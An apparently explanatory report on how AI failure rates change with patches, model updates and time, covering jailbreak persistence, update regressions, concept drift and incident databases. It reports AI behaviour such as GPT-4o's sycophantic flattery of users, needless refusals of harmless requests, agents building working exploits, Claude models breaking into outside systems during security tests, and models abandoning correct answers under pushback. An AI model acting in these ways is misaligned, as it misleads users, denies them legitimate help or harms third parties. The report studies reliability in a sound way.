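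Fixing software on people's devices can take longer still. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) followed security fixes from Linux, on which Android is based, to Google's Pixel phones. These fixes were for ordinary software vulnerabilities, but a fix for an AI model stored on a phone could face similar delays. The median time for a fix to reach Google's shared Android code was 21.5 days among completed fixes, but at least 71.4 days when cases still unfixed were included. Leaving out the unfixed cases, which is the right-censoring mistake, makes repair look more than three times as fast as it was.

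The fixes that reached Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones took a median of 181 days. This median comes from only eight cases and also excludes vulnerabilities that were still unfixed. When they were released, 64.1% of the phone software versions in the study contained at least one of the vulnerabilities that were already public.

A published fix can help attackers during that wait, because it shows them where the flaw is. Shehada and Qian gave AI agents 152 published vulnerabilities, and the agents built working attacks for 17. A successful attack took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost $321. A company that changes a filter on its own servers doesn't have to publish the change, so attackers have less to learn from it.

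Jailbreaks are hardest to fix in models with released weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a better model, but the old copies keep their weaknesses. In Chu and colleagues' tests, one well-known prompt succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and 0% of the time on Meta's later Llama 3. Anyone who kept an unchanged copy of Vicuna can still use that prompt, and any jailbreaks discovered later add to the ones that already work.

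A business that runs such a model can add its own filters. Chu and colleagues found that eight filters and other defenses together stopped all the human-written jailbreak prompts they tested, but four other jailbreak methods still succeeded 17% to 34% of the time. People who want harmful answers can also run the model themselves without filters, and no company can ban them for trying too often.

### Fixes that refuse more

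The easiest way to stop a jailbreak is to refuse anything that resembles it, which also blocks legitimate requests. Those needless refusals are failures too, so a fix can make exploits rarer while making ordinary errors more common.

Piet and colleagues' figures give an idea of the cost. Suppose a service receives 1 million ordinary prompts and 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day.

| Filter | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts blocked |
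|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 958 | 1,000 |
| Trained once, set to block more | 980 | 10,000 |
| Retrained every week | 997 | 1,000 |

Making the old filter stricter catches 22 more jailbreaks and blocks 9,000 more ordinary prompts. Weekly retraining catches 39 more without blocking any extra ordinary prompts, at least when attackers change their methods as slowly as they did in that data.

OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but acknowledges that they can interfere with harmless work. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. "Potentially harmful" is a broad category, so the tenfold increase doesn't show how many real attacks the safeguards stopped.

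The models themselves, tested without those filters, have not simply become more cautious. The table sets OpenAI's figures for needless refusals beside the biology results given earlier:

| Model | Unsafe answers to the most severe requests | Needless refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |

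From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, unsafe answers fell by more than half and needless refusals doubled. GPT-5.5 then removed most of the extra refusals with hardly any loss of safety, so the trade-off between the two isn't fixed. Sol made even fewer needless refusals but gave slightly more unsafe answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

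## Does a model update reset the failure rate?

A model update usually only partly resets the failure rate. The new version still gets right most of what the old one did, but it fails at some things that used to work. In the best-documented cases, developers took between four days and almost five weeks to correct these new failures.

### Right answers that an update loses

A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted them in five updates of fairly small open-weight models. One update was from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two generations of Alibaba's model. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher, which implies roughly these counts:

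| | Qwen3 right | Qwen3 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 right | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| Qwen2.5 wrong | 428 | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| Total | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

The update gained 428 right answers and lost 365. Anyone who looked only at the average would see a small improvement of 63.

The rate of negative flips depends on the denominator, and researchers use three. Sheng and Lu divide by the old version's right answers, which gives 29.3% here. An early paper on the problem, *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), divides by all inputs, which gives 12.2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a measure that divides by the new version's errors, which gives 21.6% here, the share of Qwen3's errors that were on questions Qwen2.5 got right.

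In Sheng and Lu's tests, between 2.6% and 55.2% of the old version's right answers flipped to wrong after an update. The lowest rate was also for the Qwen update, which lost only 31 of 1,196 right answers on school-level math problems. Updates that brought large overall improvements could still cause many flips. Google's Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on the 3,000 multiple-choice questions but lost 24.7% of the older model's right answers. *MUSCLE* (2024) reported flip rates above 60% for some updates, and more flips when the overall improvement was smaller.

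Some flips happen by chance. If two models guess at random on questions with four options, the second will miss, on average, three quarters of the questions that the first got right. Accuracy on Sheng and Lu's hardest multiple-choice test was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Chance also affects AI agents' results because the same version can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran each task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where developers allowed it, and still found that agents often failed at tasks they had already completed. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each task both before and after an update, a single run of each version would show it failing about 20% of the tasks it had previously completed, even though its reliability was the same. Running the old version twice would show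 how many results to expect to change without an update.

Commercial models also get some answers wrong after an update that they got right before. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used the same prompt to ask successive models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones.

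| Update | Share of all grades that went from right to wrong | Approximate share of the old version's right grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 22.6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 5% |

The paper describes the first column of figures as shares of the old version's right grades, but the figures fit its accuracy results only if they are shares of all grades. GPT-5 mini was about 21 points less accurate than GPT-4o mini, so at least 21% of all grades must have gone from right to wrong. Losing 28% of the old right grades would account for only about 16% of all grades.

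The same update can lower accuracy for one customer and raise it for another. On one of the two test collections, moving to GPT-5 mini reduced accuracy from 55.8% to 35.6% with the simple prompt above. With a second prompt, which had the model answer a list of questions about each passage, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 45.1%.

### The drift statistic

Researchers have worried about changes between versions since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, cite that paper as evidence that successive releases can behave differently even as their overall ability improves. They propose a simple measure of the change, the probability that two successive versions treat the same request differently:

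D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Here x is a request drawn from normal use, and gₜ(x) is what version t does with it, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or approving an action. A developer estimates D by running both versions on a saved set of requests.

Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 requests and declines 100. The new version declines 60 that the old one answered and answers 40 that the old one declined. The share of requests declined rises only from 10% to 12%, but D is 10% because the two versions treat 100 of the 1,000 requests differently. A reviewer can then read those 100 requests and judge which changes were improvements.

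D doesn't count changes in the other 900 requests. Both versions answered 840 of them, and the new answers could all be wrong without affecting D. In the Qwen example, if both versions answered every question, D would be zero despite the 365 lost answers. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring the answers for correctness. D also gives every changed request the same weight, so a wrongly approved payment counts the same as a refusal to rewrite a meeting note.

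### Twenty new faults every twenty weeks

Repeated updates can keep a product's failure rate from improving over the long run, even when the rate falls after every release. Suppose a developer releases a new version every 20 weeks, and each version adds 20 faults that users can find. As in the Goel–Okumoto model, users find each remaining fault at a rate of 0.1 per week, and the developer fixes it immediately.

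Over 20 weeks, a fault has a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%, of escaping discovery. If S is the number of faults just after a release, then 0.135S are left when the next version adds another 20. In the long run S settles where the two balance:

S = 20 + 0.135S, so S = 23.1

| Release | Faults just after release | Failures per week at release | Failures per week 20 weeks later | Average per week |
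|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Second | 22.7 | 2.3 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Third | 23.1 | 2.3 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Long run | 23.1 | 2.3 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

Every release shows infant mortality, with the failure rate falling by 86% in 20 weeks. Yet the product doesn't get more reliable from one version to the next, because users find 20 faults in each cycle and the next version introduces 20 more. A customer who waits ten weeks before installing each new version will avoid the highest failure rates in each cycle, but won't see any improvement from year to year.

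The long-run average failure rate is the number of new faults per release divided by the weeks between releases. Finding faults faster doesn't change it. If users found each fault at a rate of 0.2 a week, failures would start at 4.1 a week and fall to 0.07, but the average would still be one a week. Releasing less often lowers the average only if the larger releases don't add proportionally more faults, since 40 new faults every 40 weeks also average one a week.

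The average falls if each release adds fewer faults than the one before. If each added 10% fewer, the average would halve after about seven releases, or 2.7 years. Testing that caught half of the new faults before release would halve it immediately.

Replacing the old model with a newly trained one might eliminate the old faults entirely. Each version would then start with only its own 20 faults, and the average failure rate would be 0.86 a week instead of one. This full reset would be slightly better than carrying old faults forward, provided the new model has no more than 20 faults of its own.

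The example counts one failure per fault because the developer fixes each fault immediately. In a real service, thousands of people can run into the same fault before anyone fixes it, so the number of failures also depends on how long it takes to detect and undo a bad change.

### OpenAI and Anthropic's bad updates

Two developers have published dates for six problems of this kind.

| Problem | Began | Recognized | Repaired | Days |
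|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became too agreeable | April 24, 2025 | By April 27 | About April 29 | 5 |
| Claude, first bug | August 5, 2025 | Around the start of September | September 4 | 30 |
| Claude, second bug | August 26, 2025 | Around the start of September | September 5 | 10 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | User reports soon afterward | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Cause took over a week to confirm | April 10 | 15 |
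| Claude Code, length limits | April 16, 2026 | By April 20 | April 20 | 4 |

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

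OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. The drift statistic would probably have missed the problem as well, because ChatGPT was still answering the same requests and only the content of its answers had changed.

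Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public record of the Claude incident, describes two separate bugs. The first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for almost a month and got worse on August 29. It had been active for about four weeks when Anthropic opened the incident. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and two other models. Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped it isolate the bugs and that it had not reduced quality on purpose.

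The 2026 case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and two related products. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, the model's weights were not at fault, and customers who connected to the models directly were unaffected. The three changes were:

1. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning so that users would wait less. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic eventually reversed the change.
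2. On March 26, it tried to save costs by clearing old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things and repeated itself.
3. On April 16, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

At least one of these problems was active on about 41 of the 47 days from March 4 to April 20. Because each affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a vague, general decline. The third change went out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.7, so anyone comparing Opus 4.6 in Claude Code before that date with Opus 4.7 after it would have mixed up the effects of the new model and the instruction.

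These cases support the idea of a reset, and the Claude Code case shows that one can happen without a change to the weights. But neither company published failures per request, so we can't fit a failure curve. The repair times, like those published for jailbreaks, come only from cases that a company chose to describe, so they are probably shorter than usual.

### Evidence against a full reset

A new version inherits much of its predecessor's behavior. Qwen3 missed 29% of the questions that Qwen2.5 got right. It would have missed about 56% if it had been an unrelated model and every question had been equally hard. The difference overstates how much Qwen3 inherited, because even unrelated models would both tend to get the easy questions right.

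Qwen3 also failed mostly on questions that Qwen2.5 had got wrong, which accounted for 78% of its 1,692 errors. But in the repeated-release example, 86% of the faults just after a release are new, because users have already cleared out most of the old ones. Real updates may therefore cause a smaller jump in the failure rate than in the example, particularly for the many wrong answers that nobody reports or repairs.

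Small, frequent updates seem to cause smaller resets than new generations do. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, between May and September 2026. Yu and colleagues found that the updates lost fewer correct grades as the series went on, ending with the 2.3% in the table above. But the model didn't become a better judge. With the simple prompt, its accuracy fell from 48.3% for version 3.6 to 46.7% for version 3.8 on one collection, and from 53.6% to 51.2% on the other.

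Over longer periods, some kinds of reliability have improved from one model generation to the next, while others have hardly improved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. Newer models broke fewer rules in a simulated customer service job, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. But they were not much more consistent from run to run, and smaller models often did as well as or better than larger ones.

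If every release were a full reset with the same number of new faults, failure rates would show no trend by release date. The lasting gains in following rules are evidence against that. The weak progress on consistency is closer to the repeated-release example, in which the long-run average never falls. But like the jailbreak comparisons between generations, the study didn't follow any model as it aged. It also used benchmark tasks and left out deliberate attacks.

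Fault reports from users of open models are similarly mixed. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* found 68% fewer confirmed failure reports for Llama 3 than for Llama 2, but almost the same number for Qwen2.5 (247) as for the original Qwen (245). These counts aren't adjusted for how many people used each model or how long it had been out. Llama 2 had been available for about 21 months when the data ended in April 2025, and Llama 3 for about 12. If both had received reports at the same constant monthly rate, Llama 3 would have had about 43% fewer. The rest of the drop could reflect a real improvement or fewer people reporting problems to that project.

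The mix of failures also changed. Among the Qwen reports, cases of incorrect behavior rose from about 51 to 99. For Llama, incorrect behavior rose from 14.0% to 29.4% of reports, but the number of cases, calculated from those percentages, fell from about 15 to 10. Llama crashes fell much further, from about 87 to 21. A new generation can therefore benefit from earlier repairs to installation and setup and still give wrong answers.

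### Making the reset smaller

Regression tests check whether an update has broken anything that worked in the previous version. Abbas and colleagues recommend running every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. The permanent set shows whether old faults have come back. The fresh set is needed because a developer can gradually fit a model to any test that never changes, as happens with saved jailbreaks.

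The tests have to be large to catch small losses. Suppose two versions get different results on 10% of tasks. With 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is 1 point, and the same drop is unlikely to be chance. The tests also have to cover the right things. Anthropic had tested its length limits for several weeks without seeing any loss, and found the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of tests.

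Testers also need to use the version that customers will get. Two unrelated experiments, one run only inside Anthropic, hid the lost-reasoning bug and made it harder for the company to reproduce. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version and that it will run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

Staged rollouts limit how many people a bad update reaches. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, a new fault makes one in 1,000 fail, and the developer notices after 200 failures and needs two days to repair it. If the update stays live during the repair, releasing it to everyone at once would cause about 2,200 failures, while limiting it to a fraction of users would cause fewer.

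| | Released to everyone | Released to 5% first |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 1,000 | 50 |
| Time until the developer notices | About 5 hours | 4 days |
| Failures during the two-day repair | 2,000 | 100 |
| Total failures | 2,200 | 300 |

The staged rollout reduces the number of failures during the repair, because the fault affects only a few users while the developer fixes it. It doesn't reduce the number before the developer notices the fault, since that takes 200 failures either way. It also means a longer wait for everyone who would have benefited from the update.

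Testing an update on a small group first helps only if the developer measures the right thing. OpenAI tried the sycophantic update on a small number of users and released it partly because they approved of it. It has since said that it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good, and that it will sometimes let volunteers try a version earlier. Anthropic plans gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might make its models less capable.

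Rolling back to the previous version can fix a fault before anyone understands it. OpenAI's rollback took about a day. In the slower Claude cases, most of the delay came from recognizing the problem, finding its cause or deciding to reverse a deliberate choice, so a faster rollback system would have saved little time.

Reverting an update also loses its improvements. Returning from Qwen3 to Qwen2.5 would recover the 365 lost answers but lose the 428 new ones. In Yu and colleagues' test, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 changed 6.7% of all grades from right to wrong, while moving back changed 21.8%.

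Sheng and Lu had the old model handle the 10% of requests that looked most likely to go wrong on the new one. Of the three examples they highlight, only a Gemma update tested on 164 programming problems gave a clear net gain. There, the method recovered 5 of the 17 answers the update had lost and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. They chose the signal for picking requests after seeing the results, so the method might do worse on a new update. *MUSCLE* instead trains an add-on that keeps the new model closer to the old one's right answers. With the add-on, fewer right answers turned wrong and most of the update's gains remained. It worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate.

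A full rollback can also bring back security problems. If the update trained the model to resist a jailbreak, the jailbreak will work again on the old version, unless the developer put the fix in a separate filter that can stay in place.

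## Does an unchanged model wear out?

Model weights don't corrode, but an unchanged version can still start to fail more often. The cause has to be something around the weights, such as the questions people ask, the facts, the data feed or the way people use the answers. (Better searchers can also turn up old faults, as they did in Firefox.)

### New questions and new right answers

Input drift is a change in what people ask a model. Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same question.

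Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month. It gets 1% of routine questions wrong and 10% of unusual ones.

| Situation | Routine questions | Unusual questions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 9,000 | 1,000 | 190 |
| Input drift | 7,000 | 3,000 | 370 |
| Concept drift | 9,000 | 1,000 | 685 |

In the last row, the shop has shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14, and 500 of the routine questions depend on it. The chatbot used to get 5 of those wrong and now gets all 500 wrong.

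Input drift can just as easily lower the failure rate, if unusual questions become rarer. Concept drift nearly always raises the failure rate of a model that started out accurate. Concept drift is also harder to notice, because the questions look the same as before.

### Vela and colleagues' 128 ageing curves

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard kinds of prediction model on 32 datasets, which makes 128 combinations. For each one they simulated 20,000 deployments. They trained the model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a later random date, and compared the two errors:

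relative error = error at the later date / error at training

Quality declined with age in 91% of the combinations. Some errors rose gradually, while others stayed low for a year and then rose sharply. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew. Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons, so anyone who watched for only six months could have mistaken a seasonal change for wear.

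On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year while a simpler model stayed accurate. Something in the data must have changed, because a fixed model has the same expected error for as long as its data come from the same distribution. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt jumps in the quantity being predicted, but its relationship to the other variables can change without a jump. The comparison shows that some models tolerate such changes better than others, but the researchers go too far when they conclude from such cases that the causes of ageing should be corrected in the models and not in the data.

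The 91% figure is also less general than it sounds. Fifteen of the datasets come from US airports and eleven from US stocks, so a bad year for air travel could affect almost half of the datasets. The figure is the share of combinations that declined and doesn't show how large the declines were. None of the models was a language model.

*Tracking Adaptation Time*, by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, raises a more general problem, which is that accuracy may fall simply because the later data is harder. *Drift Happens* (2026) reduces this problem by averaging accuracy over many training dates for each gap between training and testing, and Vela and colleagues' use of random dates has much the same effect. Another solution is to retrain a second model as time passes and measure how much better it does than the unchanged one.

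### Hospital models that nobody changed

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They trained a model to predict which patients the hospital would admit, using 133,814 visits to an Australian emergency department in 2016 and 2017. They then ran it unchanged on records from 2018 to 2023.

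The model still ranked patients well, giving an admitted patient a higher score than a discharged one 87.5% of the time, compared with 86% in training. But its forecast of the beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 a day. Retraining every three or six months reduced that to between 4 and 4.5. The retrained models' bed forecasts also got worse over the six years, which suggests that the later years were harder to predict. The worst quarter was early 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave, so the decline looks more like the effect of a sudden change than of steady wear.

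In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in real clinical use for 18 to 24 months, excluding any that developers retrained or adjusted. The table gives each system's figures before release, in the first six months and afterward. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that high risk estimates tend to be too high and low ones too low.

| What the system predicts | Ranking score | Calibration slope |
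|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| A diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

All four got worse from the start, the opposite of infant mortality. The first drop may partly reflect the difference between clean test data and live hospital data, so the second drop is better evidence of ageing. The decline was associated much more strongly with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results that weren't ready when the model ran, than with changes in the patients' demographics. If those inputs caused the decline, fixing the data feed might restore much of the performance without changing the model.

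Some of the apparent wear could even result from the model's success. If staff act on a warning and prevent a patient from deteriorating, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Kopanitsa acknowledges that using a system can influence the outcomes used to judge it.

Other medical models have declined slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models trained on each single year from 2008 to 2017 on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had a ranking score of 0.852 and the 2017 model 0.878. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, a model of severe tooth loss from 2016 ranked people almost as well in 2024, but it predicted about 27% more cases than there were. Ranking seems to stay accurate longer than risk estimates do, so a hospital that checks only the ranking could miss errors in the estimates.

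### Stale knowledge

Concept drift in language models is mostly stale knowledge. A model learns facts such as who runs a company or what a law requires from text that ends at some date, and some of those facts later change.

Well before today's models, *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) defined a score for the average performance lost with each step in time between the training and test data. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) found that models were less accurate on questions from after their release. The largest drop was 39%, and Claude 3 Opus had the smallest.

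A model that can search the web or a company's files doesn't need to remember everything, but it depends on what it finds. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that retrieved evidence can get worse, or the meaning of a tool's results can change, while the system still passes the tests it passed at release.

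### The date in the prompt

The current date can also affect a model directly. For many models, software automatically inserts the date in hidden text before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date and removed the usual randomness from the models' choice of words, so any difference in the output came from the date.

Researchers retested 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with the date set to April 26, 2026. All 786 worked again under that date. Under each of eight other dates between 2024 and 2026, 15% to 32% of them failed. More than half failed on at least one of those dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

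This doesn't mean that the model gets safer over time. Zahran and colleagues started with jailbreaks that worked, so a new date could only turn successes into failures. Prompts that failed on April 26 might work on another day. On ordinary test questions, switching between two dates typically turned 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Overall accuracy moved by only about 2 percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out.

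The date therefore seems to add noise rather than steady wear, but the noise could mislead a researcher looking for infant mortality. Suppose the researcher saves 100 jailbreaks that work on launch day and retries them a month later. If the model behaved like Llama-3.2-3B, 15 to 32 of them might stop working even though the model hadn't changed. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 10% to 16% stopped working. Using the same date in the prompt both times avoids the problem.

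### Agents whose memory fills up

AI agents that keep notes between sessions come closest to wearing out, because their memory changes even when their weights don't. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten memory systems recalled facts over 50 sessions.

With the model GPT-6 Luna, a system that repeatedly summarized its own notes had lost 56% of the facts by the end. A system that stored everything and searched it lost none, but its accuracy on those facts fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50 because similar entries made the right one harder to find. It rarely answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else.

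Claude Haiku 5.5 lost only 1% of the facts when it managed its own notes, so the decline isn't inevitable. The researchers also planted confusing entries on purpose, so real agents may decline more slowly. Wiping the memory would presumably remove both the clutter and everything useful the agent had stored.

### Ageing within one conversation

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied survival analysis to single conversations in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. They asked nine models questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was right, and then challenged the model up to eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?" A conversation fails at its first wrong answer and is right-censored if it has none after eight rounds.

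With h(t) as the hazard in round t, the share still correct after t rounds is:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

A constant hazard of 10% a round would leave 43% of conversations correct after eight rounds. In the test, however, the hazard seems to have risen. Of 140 conversations, 88 failed, at round 5.7 on average, whereas with a constant hazard and the same number of failures the average would be about round 3.9. The messages ranged from mild doubt to false claims of expertise, so the rise could be due to harsher messages coming later.

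Abrupt changes from one message to the next raised the hazard, by an estimated factor of 4.7 for GPT-4o. A larger total change over the conversation appeared to lower the hazard, which Li and colleagues interpret as models adapting. But this total can only grow with each round, so longer conversations will tend to have higher totals whether or not models adapt.

This kind of ageing starts again with every new conversation, so it would raise a version's failure rate over the months only if people began having longer or more argumentative conversations with it.

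### Users who trust the model more

People may also give a model harder tasks once they trust it, which raises the failure rate just as the unusual questions did in the chatbot example. Or they may check its work less. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and checking an answer always reveals any error in it. If users check 90% of the answers, about 2 errors get through, but about 14 do if they later check only 30%. Harm could rise sevenfold even though the model fails as often as before.

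There is little evidence on this. Two of Kopanitsa's systems recorded whether staff accepted or overrode alerts, and their responses had no clear link to the decline in calibration. But calibration measures the quality of the risk estimates, so it wouldn't show whether staff had begun to trust them too much.

### Retirement before old age

Developers withdraw most hosted models before slow wear would be easy to see. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eleven retired models with a date in their names. They were retired 12 to 25 months after those dates, with a median of 14. A Kaplan–Meier estimate that also includes models still in service gives a median of about 16 months. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists models that were due to shut down in July 2026, 16 to 19 months after the dates in their names.

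The reasons Anthropic and OpenAI give for retiring models have nothing to do with wear. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. OpenAI wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model. A company can also retire a model from one product and keep it in another. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026 but remained available to programmers.

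Short service lives make a slow rise in the failure rate hard to detect. Suppose a version's rate grows by 10% a year. Over 14 months, the rate in the second half would be only about 6% higher than in the first, and an analyst would need about 5,000 recorded failures for that difference to be statistically significant. Over five years, the difference would be 27%, and about 270 failures would be enough.

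Faster wear could still appear before a model is retired. Kopanitsa's systems had lost calibration within their first six months, and a chatbot that explains a refund rule is wrong as soon as the rule changes. Slow wear is more likely to appear in hospital software that stays in use for years and in downloaded copies of open models such as Llama-3.2-3B, which has a stated knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

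## What do incident databases and outage logs show?

Incident databases show that AI systems can fail on their first day or after many months of service, but not whether failures become rarer as a version ages. The main databases don't record how much people used a system, and many entries don't identify the exact version. Outage logs have better dates, but many outages come from a company's servers rather than its model.

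### How three databases collect cases

Human editors at the AI Incident Database gather press reports about an event and give it a number. By late November 2026 the numbers had reached 1836, according to the database's *Large language model developers*. The editors added 109 incidents from February to April and 148 from May to July.

That increase doesn't mean that AI failed more often. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that an editor's interests can produce clusters of entries, such as one from Kosovo that came from a deliberate search of older local news. Entries 1471 to 1592 include 119 with an event date. Only about a third of those events happened in the three months when the editors added the entries, and one dates from January 2020.

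Many entries also aren't about an AI system failing. Of the 148 added from May to July, 64 concern scams, political influence operations or fake sexual images, and in most of these the AI did what its user wanted.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles about AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. By early December 2026 it had recorded about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

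Hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include warnings, such as a speech by the head of MI6 and a plea to Congress by Bill Gates, as well as events. The monitor can also count one story twice, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and tends to treat later ones as a new event. On December 4, it had two entries for the same fall in Bitcoin's price.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled a smaller and stricter database, *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source for cases involving AI agents and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They left out ordinary jailbreaks that only produced text.

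Security researchers' disclosures and experiments account for 285 of the 487 records, but only 5 of those involved harm to a real party. The closest match to ordinary errors is a group of 92 other records, which cover failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those caused harm. The total depends heavily on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 75 came from one security research site.

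### What a curve by age would need

Plotting incidents by system age requires the exact version, its release date and the date of each incident. Calculating a failure rate also requires the amount of use at each age.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | Numbered up to 1836 | About 19,660 | 487 |
| Date | Usually the event | The event in the news | Disclosure, with varying precision |
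| Exact version | Sometimes | Sometimes, in the summary | No field described |
| Release date | No | No | No |
| Amount of use | No | No | No |

A model's release date is easy to look up if the version is known, but the version is often missing because a news story or lawsuit may mention only "ChatGPT". GPT-4o is the only language model identified by version in the titles of entries 1471 to 1592.

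A model's name isn't precise enough to show how old the faulty version was. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it several times under the same name. The April 2025 update made it sycophantic, so this failure appeared in a new version 11 months after GPT-4o's launch.

The recorded date can be wrong too. The AI Incident Database lists July 30, 2026 as the date Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems during a security test. Anthropic released the model on April 16, so it would have been 105 days old. But Anthropic first described the case in late July, so July 30 looks like the announcement date. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes the tests as pre-release evaluations, which would put the break-in before launch.

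### The age of six versions when they failed

Six cases have dates good enough to calculate an age.

| Version | Release | Failure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | February 5, 2026 | Broke into an outside system during a test, January 2026 | Not yet released |
| Microsoft's Tay | March 23, 2016 | Posted abuse on Twitter | Under 1 day |
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | Flattered users, recognized by April 27 | Up to 3 days |
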